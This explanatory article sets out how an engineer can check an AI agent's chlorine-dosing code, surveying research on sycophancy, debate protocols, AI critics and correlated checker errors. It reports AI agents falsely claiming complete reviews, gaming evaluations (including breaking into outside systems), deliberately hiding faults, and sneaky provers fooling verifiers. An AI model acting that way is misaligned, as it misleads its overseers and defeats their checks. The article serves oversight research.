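*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models and found that they were more sycophantic the more firmly a prompt stated a view, and that instructions triggered sycophancy most consistently. The engineer should therefore avoid requests like "Confirm that the sensor code is safe". It is better to ask "What does the program do if the temperature reading stops changing?" because this question does not suggest an answer, and the engineer can test the reply.

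Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot sweeps the mess under the rug. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to predict the output of software tools. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which earned higher scores from an AI judge although the predictions were no more accurate. The paper also cites a test in which the judge was harder to fool, and persuasive answers with no relevant information won less than 1% of comparisons.

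Agents can go much further to influence their scores. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. It also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that models cheat more on its hardest tasks. This fits the approval formula, since a system gains most from looking successful when it can't actually succeed.

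### False reports of finished work

A reviewer who can't follow everything an agent does often relies on its final report. Smyth and colleagues tested how accurate such reports are by asking 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to process in full. The researchers checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

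Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled people:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
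| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Even if every agent that opened all the files also claimed a complete review, more than half of those claims would have been false. The agents that made false claims missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

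False reports are also common in ordinary work, though apparently less so. Yang and colleagues studied 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true. In a separate collection of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the task's success.

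In one case, a user reported that a program could not find certain database tables. The agent added code to create them and said this solved the problem, but the same errors appeared when the user restarted the program. The agent's code discarded every command it was meant to run because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the change it described but had not confirmed that it worked. After users challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

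Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared reports from agents that built or improved other agents with records of what they had done. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could be as high as 13%. But an agent has little to gain from falsely admitting failure, so it makes sense to believe "I did not test the sensor code" more readily than "I tested everything".

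None of these studies traced the false reports to a particular kind of training. Yang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour claims of completion because a report's accuracy is harder to measure. That is plausible, but a system could also produce a false report by summarising a long task badly.

### Honest error, learned persuasion and deliberate deception

The same defect can arise in different ways. In an honest error, the agent gives its best estimate, but it is wrong. In learned persuasion, training has favoured outputs that look right, and the agent produces them without any plan to mislead. In deliberate deception, the agent has information that the output is wrong but presents it as right to create a false belief.

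| Kind of error | How the sensor defect could have arisen | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent did not consider that the sensor might fail | Ask where the agent is least certain, and test those parts |
| Learned persuasion | Raters rewarded tidy code and rarely tested it with broken sensors | Ignore how polished the work looks, and write independent tests |
| Deliberate deception | The agent noticed the defect and hid it to get the program approved | Use evidence that the agent cannot alter or predict, and restrict what it can do |

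If errors are honest, the agent can help to find them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites research showing that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. The engineer can ask the agent to rank the parts of the program by its confidence in them, then spend more time checking those it is least confident in. The engineer would also learn little about the code that controls the pumps from an honest mistake in the display screens, beyond the fact that the agent makes mistakes.

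If the agent has learned to persuade, its confidence is less useful as evidence that it is right, because raters may have rewarded confident answers. The engineer's past success at catching ordinary bugs is also a poor guide to whether they will catch the agent's mistakes, since training may have removed the errors that people notice and left the rest. The engineer should focus on testing conditions that a rater with ten minutes would probably have missed, such as a sensor that fails in August and causes trouble in December.

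If the agent is deceiving people deliberately, it may adapt to the review, so the engineer should choose some of the tests at random after the agent has finished and run them on a computer it cannot access. One confirmed deception would also be a reason to recheck everything else the agent delivered, because it might have hidden other defects for the same reason. Its good record on earlier tests would be less reassuring, since it might behave differently when it expects to be checked.

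A single fault is rarely enough to tell whether an agent lacked information, was careless or misled deliberately. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, its own record shows that it had the information to answer correctly, but the false claim could still be careless rather than deliberate. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by defining overclaiming without reference to intent.

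Methods that detect deliberate deception may also miss persuasion that a model learned from being trained for approval. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. It did little better than chance on programs from the approval-trained model. An earlier version had distinguished good programs from flawed ones almost perfectly when the programs came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to insert flaws.

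Since the engineer usually can't tell the causes apart, it is sensible to prepare for learned persuasion by default. The precautions also catch honest errors, and most take little effort. The engineer can start by comparing the agent's report with a log that the agent cannot edit, checking whether the agent opened every file it claims to have reviewed, whether the last test run came after the last change to the code, and whether the results in the log match those in the report. In one case from *AgentSWE*, an agent vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run, which the second check would have exposed. For a program that controls chlorine, the precautions against deliberate deception are worth taking too.

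The utility can also ask the developer what the agent was rewarded for during training, whether the raters had enough time and information to recognise a wrong answer, and whether anyone later checked their ratings against the facts. It should ask whether the agent could earn more reward by admitting it had not finished a task than by falsely claiming it had. If the developer can't answer, the engineer should assume training rewarded work that looked right.

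## Using other AI systems as checkers

The engineer could also ask a second AI system to look for faults in the dosing program. It can read in minutes what would take the engineer 50 hours. But its answer is one more AI output that someone has to check or trust, so it helps only if it gives the engineer something easier to check than whether the whole program is safe.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads an output and lists possible faults. For example, it might report that a program keeps using the last temperature reading when the sensor fails. An engineer can test that claim in half an hour, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. They still have to judge whether each reported fault is real and whether it matters. If the critic reports nothing, they have to judge how much to trust that result, which depends on how often the critic misses faults of that kind.

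Some software companies already use critics on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk about work at OpenAI, describes a model that reviews every change developers propose to the company's internal code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The model did much better when given all the surrounding code rather than only the changed lines.

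Developers can adjust how readily a critic reports issues. When it is set to report every possible issue, it finds more of the real ones but also raises many false alarms. Suppose a critic on this setting lists 40 issues with the dosing program, of which 5 are real, and on a more selective setting lists 6, of which 4 are real. At 15 minutes per issue, the engineer needs 10 hours to check the long list and an hour and a half to check the short one. Finding the fifth real issue therefore takes another 8.5 hours, or $850 at the engineer's rate. That is worth paying if the issue could make people ill, but not if it only affects a display screen.

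Some issues take far longer than 15 minutes to check. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to assess the reviewer's comments, but Trębacz says it is very hard to tell whether a comment is right when the code is someone else's. It can be hard even for the person who wrote the code. Trębacz recalls thinking some comments were wrong and finding only after an hour's work that the model was right, and an engineer with a deadline might have dismissed those comments.

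Trębacz also warns that developers have started to rely on the reviewer and may assume that code is safe once the reviewer approves it. OpenAI monitors how many issues remain, and in November 2025 the problem did not seem large. But OpenAI can only count issues that someone has noticed, so this measure would be slow to reveal silent defects. At the water utility, the engineer can reduce the risk by writing down possible faults before opening the critic's report.

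### Splitting the task into parts

Some questions are too complicated to judge all at once, even after a critic has raised them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two related ways to break them up. In factored cognition, a person splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. Iterated distillation and amplification automates this by training a model to imitate a person working with AI helpers. The model then becomes the helper in the next round, so the person and helpers can take on harder tasks each time.

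To find out whether the dosing program handles sensor failures, the engineer could ask three questions about each of its four sensors: how the program detects that the readings have stopped, what dose it then orders, and whom it alerts. An AI system could answer each of the 12 questions by pointing to a few lines of code, which the engineer could check in minutes.

The engineer would also have to judge whether the answers settle the original question. All 12 answers could be right and the program could still fail when a power cut disables two sensors at once, because none of the questions covers that. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of answers. If a conclusion depends on 20 answers, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 67%.

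Large tasks need to be split at several levels. Splitting a task into ten parts, each part into ten, and each of those into ten again produces 1,000 small claims. The engineer has time to check only a few, so the method needs a good way to choose which ones.

### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, with a reward for winning. After training, a system could answer questions without a debate, but people can also stage debates about particular outputs.

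Suppose the utility wants to know how much chlorine the plant used over 1,024 days. One system, the proposer, claims the total was 20,500 kilograms, and the other, the challenger, disputes this. The true total is 20,480 kilograms. The judge has the daily records but no time to add them all up.

The proposer first has to give one total for the first 512 days and another for the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to 20,500. Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two new figures must be wrong as well, and the challenger points to it. The proposer then splits that half in two, and so on. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single day:

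| Halvings so far | Days in dispute | Proposer's figure (kg) | True figure (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 20,500 | 20,480 |
| 1 | 512 | 10,310 | 10,290 |
| 2 | 256 | 5,135 | 5,115 |
| 9 | 2 | 61 | 41 |
| 10 | 1 | 38 | 18 |

The judge looks up that day, finds 18 kilograms and rules for the challenger. This took ten additions and one look-up. The proposer could have spread the error over both halves at any step but could not have removed it. If the total had been right, the challenger would have had to dispute a correct figure every time, and the last record would have matched. Either way, the system arguing for the truth can win. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say researchers have to test this claim in each setting.

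The judge has to decide whether the parts add up to the whole and whether the last figure is right, but doesn't have to find the error. The records also have to be genuine, because a proposer that could alter them could win the debate with a false claim.

A debate about software can narrow in the same way. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one system writes a complex change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that uses a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company has installed a different version of the library. A person can look up the installed version without understanding the rest of the code.

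### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues analyzed how much debate could help a judge under ideal conditions. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If it can only check one answer and a certificate, or proof, that the answer is correct, it can settle the questions in NP. With optimal debate, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer when its memory, but not its running time, is held to the same kind of limit.

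For example, nobody could count the primes below 2^1000 by testing every number. But if one AI system claims to know the count, it and a second system can halve the range 1,000 times, so that a judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

The proof treats a debate as a game in which a proposer and a challenger take turns making statements before a judge decides. The answer to a question is yes if the proposer can get the judge to say yes whatever the challenger says. Every question in PSPACE can be put in this form, with a judge whose own task is easy.

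The theorem assumes that both systems argue perfectly and have unlimited computing power, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the systems compete and never cooperate. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant called cross-examination, in which one system writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one step that is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its result and its two inputs. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters, and judging whether a chlorine limit is safe for a particular town is much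 harder than checking one logical operation.

### When nobody can locate the flaw

In the chlorine example, the challenger could add up any set of records to find out which half was wrong. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither system can locate. Suppose the proposer claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. The challenger can use a quick mathematical test to establish that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. The challenger therefore has to guess which range to dispute, and after many guesses will almost certainly dispute a true claim and lose. The judge could run the same test here, but many other questions have no such shortcut.

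Obfuscated arguments also appeared in experiments from 2020. They are a problem for honest systems as well as deceptive ones, because a proposer may be unable to find the flaw in its own argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent, called the estimator, does not have to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then name a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. The prover has not found the factors either, so it cannot reliably show that either figure is wrong, and the estimator wins on average.

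This method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. The method therefore works only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion would not change if the probabilities of its parts were slightly different. An argument for the dosing program's safety would be more stable if it also relied on the separate chlorine monitor, because the conclusion could then hold despite a mistake about the program. Stability is also hard to define correctly. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the definition, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

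*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger can either dispute one part of the claim or object that the claim is too sensitive to changes in its parts. In the paper's example, people agree to accept a claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The proposer lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that test. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers meet it, so at least a quarter of those on the list do not belong there. Checking one listed paper at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error, and checking 11 has more than a 95% chance, no matter how many papers there are.

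If the proposer instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and the challenger would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets the challenger object that the majority is this easy to overturn, and the proposer then loses.

The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and each system does best by being honest whatever the other does. But the search gets harder as the argument gets deeper. If the systems have to split a claim three times, and each random pick has a one-in-four chance of following the error, a single attempt has a 1-in-64 chance of success. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol is "instance-optimal", meaning that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking people questions can do fundamentally better on any given problem. Both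 protocols assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly.

### What experiments have found

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels. Later experiments with language models have had more mixed results.

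*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief. In the main debate experiment, participants then read three rounds of arguments between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead discussed the question with a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

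The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and only about 90 people took part in that experiment. Combining several people's answers helped. When groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also predicted accuracy better than in the experiment with silent defects. Across the debate and group experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

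The researchers also used AI models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models' training data probably included the facts, which left them little room to improve, so the results do not show that people are better judges. All but Gemma ended up more accurate than the human participants. When the researchers told models to start from a general belief that was false half the time, accuracy began near 50%. Debate then helped some models (Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points)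 but made almost no difference to others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when they heard only from the proposer, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

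Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where debate did not help, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it began to summarise the arguments instead of testing them, much as people do when they rely on an automated aid.

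Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening arguments agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. For a decision like the engineer's, one independent critique may therefore give most of the benefit of a debate with less computation. The study covered only tasks that a computer can grade, so longer debates may be more useful for other questions.

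Another possibility is that the systems should cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debates, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement turned and could change their minds. A weaker model then judged:

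| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge contributed little to the last result. The two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and in the cases the researchers counted, the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge was almost certain to be wrong too. Always believing the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of these methods, but a judge would not usually know which model that was. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. An engineer who does not trust the agent has reason to be wary of the method, because the agent could persuade the second system to agree with it.

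The original proposal was to train models to debate, which none of these three studies did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) did so with mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model to earn the approval of a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic that argued against each solution. Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

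The critic could also learn to mislead the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanation. A human judge may need similar protection, since a critic rewarded for objections can learn to object convincingly to correct work.

A bigger difference in ability makes oversight harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker models try to catch or contain stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability on a scale used to rank chatbots, on which a 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap, even if the weaker model could first oversee a slightly stronger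 one, which would then oversee the next:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

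Debate appears to have the highest success rate, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed half the time. In all four games, the estimated success rate tended to fall as the gap widened, and for debate it levelled off near 50%. The backdoor game is the most similar to the case of an agent that deliberately hides a fault in the dosing program. However, the figures come from lines fitted to older models' results, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. The figures are therefore better evidence that a gap matters than of how often oversight would fail today.

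### Training the producer to be easy to check

Developers can also train the system that produces the work to make that work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They trained other models, the provers, to write the solutions, rewarding "helpful" provers for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and "sneaky" provers for wrong ones that it accepted. They repeated the process, so the verifier kept learning from new wrong solutions written to get past it.

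During training, the helpful provers solved more problems correctly and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under a time limit were also more accurate on those the helpful provers wrote later in training, so work that was easier for a small model to check was also easier for people to check.

Human checkers became less accurate at judging solutions from sneaky provers, which are models trained to make wrong solutions look right. Clear writing therefore doesn't prove that a solution is correct. The main difference from ordinary approval training is that a helpful prover is rewarded only when its solution is correct. To train one, developers need problems with known answers, which are far more common in mathematics than in water plant design.

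The person still has to decide whether the solution is correct, though this should take less time. They also have to trust that the developer rewarded correct work and that the system behaves the same way on tasks where nobody knows the answer. The engineer could ask the agent directly for some of the same benefits, such as short functions that each handle one kind of fault, but the agent may do this less well if its developer never trained it to.

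### The cost of shared blind spots

If one AI checker misses some faults, the utility could add a second. Suppose each checker misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults would get past both, or 10 out of 1,000. But if the second checker misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, 6% would get past both, or 60 out of 1,000.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p and q of the faults, and the correlation between their mistakes is r, the share that both miss is

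p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. In the example, an overlap of 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

They tested 15 models with freely available weights by having pairs of them judge the same true and false claims. On three of the five sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair agreed was true was in fact false. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families. For a first checker that misses 10% of faults, the formula then gives:

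| Second checker | Faults it misses | Correlation | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| From a different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| From the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| From the same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

A more accurate checker from the same model family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing a different family reduced shared errors by at most about one percentage point, while the rate of shared errors for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The models in these experiments judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work.

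Other studies also find that models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this does not explain why the correlation was so much higher among the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. As models improve, people may rely more on AI checkers while the checkers' mistakes become more alike.

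Adding many checkers does not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. Discussion among judges can also lower accuracy. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of the same model reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, but those judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

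The engineer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They could ask two checkers to judge separately whether it is true that "The program always raises an alarm when a sensor stops" and that "The program sometimes raises no alarm when a sensor stops". Exactly one of these statements is true, so if both checkers accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. This method cannot detect a shared error if each checker's answers are consistent, for example if both accept the first statement and reject the second when the program sometimes raises no alarm.

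A checker may also share a blind spot with the system it checks because both are the same model. Trębacz points out that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are both part of its Codex model, so the generator might by default write code whose faults the reviewer overlooks. If the model were misaligned, a copy of it might recognise a fault and deliberately not report it. The reviewer's agreement would then make the engineer more confident without adding any real check.

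The utility should therefore use a checker from a different developer if one of similar accuracy is available, and combine it with checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. The frozen-sensor test, for example, will expose the defect even if every AI checker misses it.

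## Judging a system by its record on questions with known answers

The engineer can also test the agent and its program on cases where someone already knows the right answer. If they do well, the engineer has some reason to trust them on cases that nobody can check. Driving tests use the same reasoning. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and the licence then covers decades of driving alone. How much trust is justified depends on how many test cases there are and how closely they resemble the cases that nobody can check.

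### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the dosing program completes n independent trials without a dangerous dose. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
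|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the record alone cannot show that. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 300 trials is still consistent with a rate as high as 1.6%.

If the engineer replays all 365 days of last year's sensor records and the program never orders a dangerous dose, the bound is 0.8% of days, or about three dangerous days a year. Any clean record is likewise compatible with about three failures in the next period of equal length. To rule out a rate above one dangerous day in 20 years, the engineer would need 60 years of clean records.

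The program sets the dose every minute, but these decisions are not independent trials. The readings at 10:01 are nearly the same as those at 10:00, so a program that handles one will almost certainly handle the other. Counting every minute as a separate trial would give 525,600 trials a year and a bound of about 1 in 175,000, which the record does not justify.

The year may also contain very few trials of the conditions that matter most. If the temperature sensor failed on six separate occasions and the program coped each time, the program's failure rate when the sensor fails could still be as high as 39%. (The 3/n approximation is inaccurate for so few trials, so this figure uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) If the sensor never failed, the clean year gives no information about how the program handles sensor failures.

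A record is also specific to one version of a system. In studies described below, researchers tested three versions of Anthropic's Fable model between August and November 2026. An agent's good record at other utilities may therefore come from a model that its developer has since replaced.

### Why checkable cases can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will be used on. Cases with known answers are rarely a random sample, because somebody had to be able to work out the answers. They tend to be shorter and better defined than other cases, and closer to what people have done before.

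Training widens the difference between questions with known answers and questions without them, because developers can reward a model for being right only when they can tell whether it is. A test on known answers therefore covers the kind of work where the model got the best feedback in training.

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about the plant. People can check 800 of the answers, and 1% of those are wrong. Of the 200 they cannot check, 15% are wrong. An engineer who assumed a 1% error rate throughout would expect 10 errors, but there are 38, and 30 of them are among the answers people cannot check.

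The system may also have been trained on the test questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare some AI training to teaching a high school student to the SAT, a US college admission test. A developer might have trained the agent on any public set of water treatment problems, so the engineer learns more by testing it on the plant's private records.

### Experiments that measure the gap

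Researchers cannot count a system's errors on questions that nobody can answer, but they can create a similar situation by keeping known answers hidden. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this, called sandwiching, in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues used it to study supervision by non-experts.

The utility could run a small test of this kind itself. It could give the engineer an older AI-written program in which a specialist has already found ten faults, and count how many the engineer finds. If the engineer finds three, the utility learns without an accident that it needs another reviewer. However, ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the specialist may have missed some as well.

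Specialists who know more than the model are becoming harder to find. In mathematics, proof checkers can partly replace them, but no comparable tool exists for questions like whether a safety plan is sensible.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. The weak model labelled training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on its labels. They also trained a copy of the stronger model on correct labels. The share of the gap that the stronger model recovered is then

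(its score − supervisor's score) ÷ (copy's score − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the stronger model 75% and the copy 90%, the stronger model has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the copy. It would have recovered none of the gap if it had only learned to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

On a collection of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the training encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer where it confidently disagreed with a label. But on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it recovered only about 10% with ordinary training. So even in 2023, the method's success on one kind of task was a poor guide to its success on another.

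Burns and colleagues warned that later models might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. That would bring them closer to the "human simulator" that Christiano and colleagues feared, a model that gives the answer a person would believe.

Later results have been fairly encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reported that strong models gain more from weak supervisors when the two have different knowledge. But all of these experiments measured the step from easy questions to hard ones, and the researchers had answers to both. Nobody has checked whether the results carry over to questions that no person can answer.

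### Clear scores and expert judgement

AI safety research includes both kinds of work, so the two can be compared directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each failure could be measured, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

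AI can also be good at choosing experiments when there is a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight research problems and a separate coding agent carry them out. To reach the same result, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempt. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the advantage of 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the lower end favours the model.

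Models do much worse when the task is to judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than chance.

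The "right answers" here are researchers' opinions. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if researchers felt strongly confident about it after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. That made the labels more reliable but also removed the close calls, where judgement is hardest. Agreement among experts also doesn't show which proposal would have led to better research.

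The format may have hurt the models too. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that people in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had done little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might raise both the human and model scores.

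Newer models have not clearly improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it in a November rerun. With 92 pairs, the differences between models mean little. Still, if general progress improved this kind of judgement, we would expect at least one of the new models to stand out.

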